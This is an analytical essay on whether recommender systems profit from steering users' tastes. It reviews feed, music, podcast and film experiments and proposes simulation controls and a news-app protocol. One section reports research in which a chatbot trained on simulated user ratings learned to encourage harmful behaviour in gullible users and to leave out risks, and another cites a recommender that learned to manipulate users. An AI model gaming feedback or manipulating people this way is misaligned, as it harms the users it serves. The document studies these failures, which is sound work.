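If people always became less valuable as they became less polarised, we would expect them to spend less time on every platform. They did not, even though the extension altered all three feeds at once and participants bring the same attitudes to each site. Not everyone uses all three sites, but the simplest explanation is that the new mix of posts suited X better than Facebook or Reddit.

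The change in polarisation was also too small for us to learn much about coupling. Even if one standard deviation of extra polarisation made a person spend 50% more time on social media, which would be a very strong effect, a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations would cut that time by only about 1.4%. The altered content's own effect on time spent could easily hide a change that small.

### Specialists and generalists in music

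The Spotify research examines narrowness of taste, the feature that made users valuable in Krueger and colleagues' news environment. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the listening of more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They scored each listener on how similar their songs were to one another, based on which songs people put in the same playlists. The score distinguishes specialists, who listen to similar songs, from generalists, who listen to a wide range.

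Generalists were much more likely to stay. Among highly active subscribers, the share who left within a year was 3 percentage points above Spotify's average for specialists and 7 points below it for generalists. Among the least active subscribers, the gap between specialists and generalists was 25 points. Generalists on the free service were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the share who did was 38 points above average for extreme generalists and 3 points above for extreme specialists.

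Suppose the average subscriber has a 20% chance of leaving each year. A highly active specialist would then have a 23% chance and a generalist 13%. If those rates stayed constant, the specialist would stay for 4.3 years on average and the generalist for 7.7, so the specialist would have to play 77% more songs a year to match the generalist's total. In fact, the least active listeners were slightly more likely to be specialists.

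This again compares different people. Anderson and colleagues point out that a keen music lover might both listen widely and keep a subscription, in which case broadening another listener's taste would not make that listener stay. Breadth of taste is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, so much of the difference could reflect listeners' lasting traits.

A one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the free service suggests the opposite. Spotify ranked the songs in certain playlists either by general popularity or by relevance to the listener. Relevance ranking increased the number of songs streamed by 25.66% for specialists but only 10.03% for generalists. This supports part of Russell's argument about predictable users, because recommending is easier when a person's tastes are narrow.

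A larger gain does not necessarily make specialists more valuable. If generalists play 100 songs under the popularity ranking, they play 110 under the relevance ranking. Specialists would overtake them only if they played at least 88 songs under the popularity ranking. The published percentages are not enough to determine whether they did.

The two results suggest that broad listening could raise a music recommender's reward over one time horizon and lower it over another. Specialists might yield more reward if it is based on songs played this week, and generalists if it is based on subscriptions kept next year. If the differences were causal, recommenders trained on these two rewards could gain by steering the same listener in opposite directions. Pinterest rewards recommendations that lead people beyond their established interests, which suggests that at least one company sees long-term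 value in breadth.

*Follow the guides* (2021) divides listeners into four types and finds that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push the variety of their listening in opposite directions, depending on the type.

### Podcasts and films

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier Spotify experiment on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw ten podcasts chosen based on their music listening, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalisation increased the average number of podcasts streamed by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one, the variety of podcast categories was 11.51% lower with personalisation.

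The extra streams came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, so they don't show that narrower listeners listen more. Holtz and colleagues separately estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either kind of recommendation. With personalisation, these people's listening became narrower and they streamed 0.082 fewer podcasts each.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring narrowing and engagement in the same people, and it does not support the idea that narrowing raises engagement. The evidence is still indirect. Group membership is a guess based on age, gender and the age of the account. People who play fewer podcasts also tend to cover fewer categories, whatever their tastes. The list of recommendations disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast, so the experiment mainly changed what people tried first.

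It is also doubtful that anyone's tastes changed. During the experiment, personalisation affected listening in parts of the app that it did not control, which might indicate new preferences, but most of the effects shrank quickly after the two weeks ended. Spotify gave everyone the personalised list about a month later, so later comparisons between the groups provide little evidence about lasting change.

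When Netflix improved its recommender, subscribers watched more and played a wider variety of titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. Some kept an old version of the recommender, while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. Viewing also shifted away from the most popular titles, mostly toward moderately popular ones.

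The experiment doesn't show that people with broader tastes watch more. Aridor and colleagues propose that tastes stay the same and the recommender gets better at finding what people already like. When the older system had too little data about a less popular title, it tended to recommend hits instead, so it made poor recommendations for people with less common tastes.

That explanation is relevant to one source of reward coupling. In Haupt's model, errors in measuring tastes made majority users easier to please than minority users. If the improvements at Netflix mainly help people whose favourites are moderately popular, they should narrow the difference in how easy those people and fans of the biggest hits are to please. A recommender would then have less to gain by turning everyone into a fan of the hits. People who prefer the least popular half of the catalogue would see little benefit,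 because the share of viewing that went to those titles barely changed.

### An experiment that would measure the coupling

A direct test would have to change people's tastes first and then measure what the changed people are worth, without letting the feed that changed them affect the measurement. It could have three stages:

1. Record each person's tastes and engagement under an ordinary feed.
2. Randomly assign people to feeds that push their tastes in different directions, with one group left alone.
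3. Return everyone to the same system, and mix in items drawn at random from the whole catalogue.

The random items are necessary because football fans and gardeners need different items to show how keen they are. Showing everyone the same popular items would make the group with more common tastes look more engaged. With random items, researchers could estimate each group's click rate for every kind of content and compare the groups' highest rates. They would also need to count the people who leave, since a group can look more engaged only because its least interested members have gone.

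Researchers would have to remove what the recommender learned in the second stage. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of that learning for a change in the users, because the learning alone can keep engagement high, as it did after the temporary campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Accounts that people started following during the second stage would cause the same confusion.

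It would be unethical to run this test by pushing people towards extremism. Researchers could instead try to broaden or narrow musical taste, or use feeds designed to reduce polarisation. Stray and colleagues' experiment would be such a test if its participants returned to the ordinary feeds at the end and the researchers kept recording their activity. Even then, the result would apply to radicalisation only if becoming more polarised has the opposite effect on engagement to becoming less polarised.

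The test would need a very large sample. A standard rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (σ/d)² people, where σ is the spread of engagement between people and d is the difference to detect. If σ is as large as average engagement, detecting a 10% difference takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting a 1% difference takes 160,000. Most feeds will change only some of the people who see them. If conversion raises a person's engagement by 10% but the feed converts only one person in 20, the average difference is 0.5% and each group needs 640,000 people. Adjusting for each person's earlier engagement would reduce these numbers, but only a platform could easily run a test on this scale.

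Even a 1% difference could matter, depending on how many clicks the platform loses while steering. A 1% increase would raise a click rate of 0.4 to 0.404. If the items that change a person get clicks at a rate of 0.1, steering increases total clicks only when it takes up less than 1.3% of the recommendations. If those items get clicks at a rate of 0.39, the limit rises to 29%. A complete test would therefore record both the clicks the platform loses in the second stage and those it gains afterwards.

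### The likely sign and size

For a music recommender with a horizon of a year or more, the best guess is that broad tastes are worth more than narrow ones, though the size of the causal effect is unknown and could be zero. Over a single session, narrow tastes may be worth more. For films and television, the Netflix experiment shows that a platform can increase engagement without narrowing what people watch, but it doesn't estimate how a person's value changes with their tastes.

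For political news on social media, the feed experiments are consistent with a small link, in either direction, between engagement and how narrow or extreme users are, or with no link. The strongest evidence that extreme users are worth more comes from political video, but almost all of it compares different people, and it mainly covers the American right. The higher engagement at the political extremes in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* is also a difference between people.

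The nearly twofold gap in YouTube viewing time is about as large as the one Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, since their strongly left-wing user's click rate can rise by 88% before reaching the cap. But viewing time and click rate are different measures, and the YouTube gap would justify their rule only if all of it came from people watching more after their tastes changed.

If polarisation instead caused a tenth of a twofold gap in click rates, it could raise the user's click rate by at most 10%, from 0.4 to 0.44. With p at its average of 1.055, a recommender that already knows the user would do best to show two opposing articles and then 28 from the user's own side. It would get 12.5 clicks in a session of 30 articles, compared with 12 if it left the user alone and 14.8 from steering under the original rule. Steering would still be profitable, but the gain would fall from 2.8 clicks to about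 half a click.

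## How can a simulation test for steering without assuming it?

Existing data don't establish how much more or less a person engages after their tastes change, so designers who simulate steering have to assume a value. If they try only one, readers can't tell how much the recommender's behaviour depended on it. Designers can avoid this by running the same simulation several times and changing one assumption each time.

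This is ordinary experimental practice, and Winecoff and colleagues argue that simulations of recommenders should meet the same standards as other experiments. They find that many don't. They compared four simulations of filter bubbles, in which users see an ever narrower range of content. Two studies attributed the narrowing to the feedback loop between the recommender and its data, and the other two, including one by Jiang and colleagues, attributed it to the users themselves. But some of the studies measured how far one person's choices narrow over time, while others measured how similar different people's choices become. A recommender could reduce one and increase the other, so their findings may not conflict.

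Winecoff and colleagues also spent months reproducing the main findings of two simulations, even though both papers described their methods in detail. Small choices in the code often changed the results a lot. Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, cites a simulation whose published description doesn't specify how users choose among the recommended items. This omission is serious for steering because the choice rule determines the best attainable click rate, m(θ). Designers could publish m(θ) for a range of preference states before training anything, since calculating it only requires finding the best item for each state.

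Some researchers build comparisons into their simulations. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, repeats an earlier study with recommenders that train once and with recommenders that keep retraining, which isolates the effect of the feedback loop. It also includes a random recommender and an ideal one that uses users' true preferences, and it averages results over 400 trials.

### Controls for steering

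The most direct control is to give every preference state the same m(θ), leave the preference dynamics unchanged and retrain the recommender. If the recommender stops shifting users' preferences, the original result depended on reward coupling. If it still shifts them, either the change is incidental drift or the recommender has another incentive, such as avoiding the reward it would lose while learning what users like. The designers can then remove the other incentives one at a time.

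Designers can also retrain the recommender with preferences held fixed, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering requires. A change in the recommender's choices is evidence of steering if it is clearly larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

A difference in reward is not enough to show steering. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) built two simulated worlds with the same users, topics and starting data. In one, seeing an item raised a user's interest in its topic and lowered their interest in the others. In the other, interests stayed fixed. One recommender showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings. It did no better than chance when interests were fixed, but its ratings rose considerably when they could change. It had moved the whole population towards the same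 topics, and average interest in two of them rose from about 3 out of 5 to more than 4.5. This recommender doesn't plan ahead, so its higher ratings came from incidental drift, not steering.

A myopic recommender trained in the same world provides a baseline for incidental drift. If the long-horizon recommender changes users no more than the myopic one, there is little reason to suspect steering. If it changes them more, the retraining comparison can test whether the effect on later preferences is the reason. The myopic learner should train without an outer selection loop, since Krueger and colleagues found that such a loop can undo myopia.

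*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator with separate settings for boredom and for the influence of clicked items on taste. The myopic baseline is given each user's current tastes and always recommends the best match. When tastes are fixed, users click all 100 recommendations in a session, so differences in taste create almost no reward coupling. With boredom and influence switched on, the baseline gets about 50 clicks, because users spend half the session too bored to click. The best long-horizon learner gets nearly 70 and bores users much less.

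That gain is evidence of planning, but it doesn't show whether the learner also changed what users liked. A run with influence and no boredom would help answer this. The simulator allows that combination, but none of the nine published environments uses it.

Designers can vary the reward coupling from positive through zero to negative, rather than testing only one positive value and zero. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, recommends plotting a "response curve", which shows how a system's behaviour changes as an assumption changes. Here, the curve should show where steering begins and whether its direction reverses when moderates become the more valuable users. A recommender that pushed users to the extremes at every setting, even when this lost clicks, would be responding to something other than reward coupling.

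Finally, researchers can estimate the coupling from data and see where the estimate falls on the curve. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built on AI agents, asks whether simulated users match both the distribution of real behaviour and people's causal responses. The causal responses matter most here, because a difference in viewing between partisans and other people doesn't show what changing one person is worth. The user model that Carroll and colleagues trained wouldn't show this either, because they gave it the rule for how precisely people choose.

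### A protocol for a small news app

A variant of the news app is simple enough to work out by hand. Moderates click general articles with probability 0.4 and partisan articles with probability 0.1. Partisans click general articles with probability 0.1 and partisan articles with probability 0.4 + c, where c is the reward coupling. Three mismatched articles in a row switch a reader to the other type, whether or not the reader clicks. Half the readers start as moderates and half as partisans, a session has 30 articles, and the app can observe each reader's current type.

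The table gives the expected clicks per session for each plan.

| c | Leave a moderate alone | Convert a moderate | Leave a partisan alone | Convert a partisan | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 11.1 | Convert partisans |
| −0.02 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.1 | Convert nobody |
| 0 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.1 | Convert nobody |
| 0.02 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 11.1 | Convert nobody |
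| 0.20 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 11.1 | Convert moderates |

Converting moderates is profitable when c is above about 0.033, and converting partisans is profitable when c is below −0.03. Between those values, the app's best policy is not to try to convert anyone.

The full protocol has four steps:

1. For each value of c, calculate the best policy exactly. There are at most 180 combinations of reader type, position in the session and number of mismatched articles in a row, so a computer can work backwards from the last article.
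2. Train 20 long-horizon recommenders, 20 more in a world where readers never change type, and 20 myopic ones.
3. Run all 60 in the world where readers can change, and count how many readers of each kind they convert.
4. Repeat the process in a world where moderates click partisan articles with probability 0.45 and partisans do the same. The best attainable rate is then 0.45 for both, but the best article for a moderate is one that converts them.

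The recommenders should produce these results if training works well:

| World | Long-horizon | Trained with fixed reader types | Myopic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | Moderates become partisans | No change | No change | Steering outwards |
| c = 0 | No change | No change | No change | No steering |
| c = −0.2 | Partisans become moderates | No change | No change | Steering towards the centre |
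| Both best rates 0.45 | Moderates become partisans | Moderates become partisans | Moderates become partisans | Incidental drift |

The exact calculation helps to interpret failures. If the long-horizon recommenders convert nobody at c = 0.2, steering would have been profitable but they didn't learn to do it. Such failures are more likely near the break-even point of c ≈ 0.033. At c = 0.05, for example, converting a moderate adds only 0.45 clicks to the original 12, so trained recommenders may not begin steering until c is well above break-even.

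A more realistic version would hide the reader's type from the app, but it should come later because hiding the type adds an incentive to convert readers instead of learning their types. Even at c = 0, an app that shows everyone general articles turns the partisans into moderates after three articles and averages 11.55 clicks out of a possible 12.

The designers should also vary how easily recommendations change people. Chaney points out that simulations exaggerate a recommender's influence when users have no other way to find items, and cites an estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. If other reading meant that it took six mismatched articles instead of three to convert a reader, converting moderates would be profitable only if c exceeded 0.075.

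Suppose data from real users then put c between −0.05 and 0.08. With three-article conversion, that range includes values at which the app would push people outwards, pull them inwards or do neither. The simulation could not predict which would happen, but it would show how precise the next estimate of c needs to be.

### When a built-in incentive is legitimate

Researchers sometimes have good reason to make steering profitable on purpose. A simulation can serve as an existence proof, which needs only one example. Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learner learned to manipulate users without any record of their opinions, which shows that this is possible regardless of where the incentive came from.

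Testing safeguards also requires a built-in incentive to steer. If steering never increased reward, a penalty on steering would appear to work even if it did nothing. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests depend on an incentive for the same reason. Krauth and colleagues argue that a recommender's failure in a simple simulation is strong evidence of a problem, though success there doesn't guarantee that it will work on a real platform.

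These arguments justify a built-in incentive if the designers declare it and draw conclusions only about what they did not build in. Adding a run with equal click rates takes little extra work and makes an existence proof more informative, because it shows whether the behaviour needs reward coupling.

### Users played by language models

In many recent simulations, a language model plays the user. It reads a description of a person and rates, chooses or replies as that person might. The designers don't have to write a formula for engagement, so their assumptions are harder to see.

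Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a chatbot instead of a recommender. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from simulated users. In most of the experiments, the same kind of model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Training encouraged replies from the top sixteenth of conversations and discouraged those from the bottom sixteenth.

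In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could get good ratings from them. They did this by changing the instructions for giving feedback and by hinting in these users' descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the other users appropriately.

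The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even when it wasn't told that gameable users were gullible. It learned faster in another version, where the only visible difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so that the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

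Williams and colleagues present this as evidence that such behaviour can emerge, not as an estimate of how common it would be. The evidence is fairly strong because the chatbot had already been through safety training and, in most settings, rarely behaved this way at the start. But the therapy experiment is not an example of steering, because the chatbot learned which replies each kind of user already rewarded and had no need to change anyone's preferences. The researchers call this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, which would involve deeper and more lasting changes.

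Another of their experiments is closer to steering. Users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling, and then decided whether to do it. Those who did had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. This link between acting and higher ratings is a form of reward coupling, although the researchers created it with prompts instead of a formula. They acknowledge that this part of the setup is unrealistic. They could test how much the result depends on it by making the experience neutral and retraining the chatbot.

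### Is reward coupling absent or only hidden?

Some simulations with language-model users rule out differences in click rates by design. *Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a simulated user as a set of probabilities over the items on a list. The probabilities add up to 1 and the user cannot ignore the list, so every list gets exactly one response whatever the user's tastes.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of choice in a simulation with up to 20,000 users. Each user picks one product per round for 15 rounds, and the recommenders retrain on the accumulated choices. Generative recommenders, which produce an item's code piece by piece, generally narrowed what users saw by less than traditional recommenders did. Because the number of picks was fixed, no recommender could gain clicks by changing a user, so the narrowing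 is not evidence that recommenders steer people to get more clicks. A recommender could still gain from changing users if it were rewarded for ratings or accurate predictions.

When users can rate pages or stop browsing, a language model's habits can create differences that nobody intended. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, examined two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both describe each user with an activity trait, which is supposed to affect only how long the user keeps browsing, and with traits that describe the user's preferences. Kim and colleagues raised one trait at a time from low to high. These are the average satisfaction scores for film recommendations:

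| Trait raised | Agent4Rec | SimUSER |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 3.18 → 7.44 | 4.85 → 7.12 |
| Conformity of ratings | 3.74 → 3.86 | 4.64 → 5.25 |
| Diversity of tastes | 3.34 → 3.50 | 4.32 → 5.05 |

More active simulated users were much more satisfied, even when nine out of ten recommendations were poor matches. They browsed more pages and accepted items that didn't suit them. In the film and music data behind the simulations, however, more active real users gave lower average ratings, although the relationship was weak for music. A recommender that could make these simulated users more active would therefore gain a reward that might not exist with real people.

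The effects of the two preference traits, which Kim and colleagues describe as marginal, could be large enough to matter for steering. In SimUSER, users with more diverse tastes were 17% more satisfied. If click rates in the news app rose by the same percentage, a rate of 0.4 would become 0.468, which is more than enough to make conversion profitable. A recommender trained on these users might learn to broaden their tastes. However, the comparison doesn't measure m(θ), because it used one recommender's lists and not the best items for each kind of user.

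Another reason to check simulated users is that they can behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who used an AI agent for the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, and often gave more favourable ratings. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. If simulated users are too alike, a simulation could miss a real difference in engagement between people with different tastes.

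In an older study of shopping, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), two language models predicted a shopper's exact next action only about 12% of the time. Even search queries had to match exactly, so a model could fail the test and still get average click rates right. None of these comparisons measured how engagement changes when a person's tastes change.

Designers can measure whether a simulated user's tastes affect the attainable reward by making two copies of the user that differ only in their described tastes. They could then search the catalogue for the items each copy responds to best and compare the scores. If one copy yields more reward, they could remove the difference by dividing each copy's responses by its best attainable score, then retrain the recommender on the adjusted reward.

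Retraining with fixed preferences takes more care when the simulated user is a language model, because anything in the prompt can change the preferences it expresses. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the prompt includes a profile that the model periodically rewrites and a record of the user's recent choices. Freezing only the profile would still let the recent choices influence what the user picks next, so the designers would have to freeze both.
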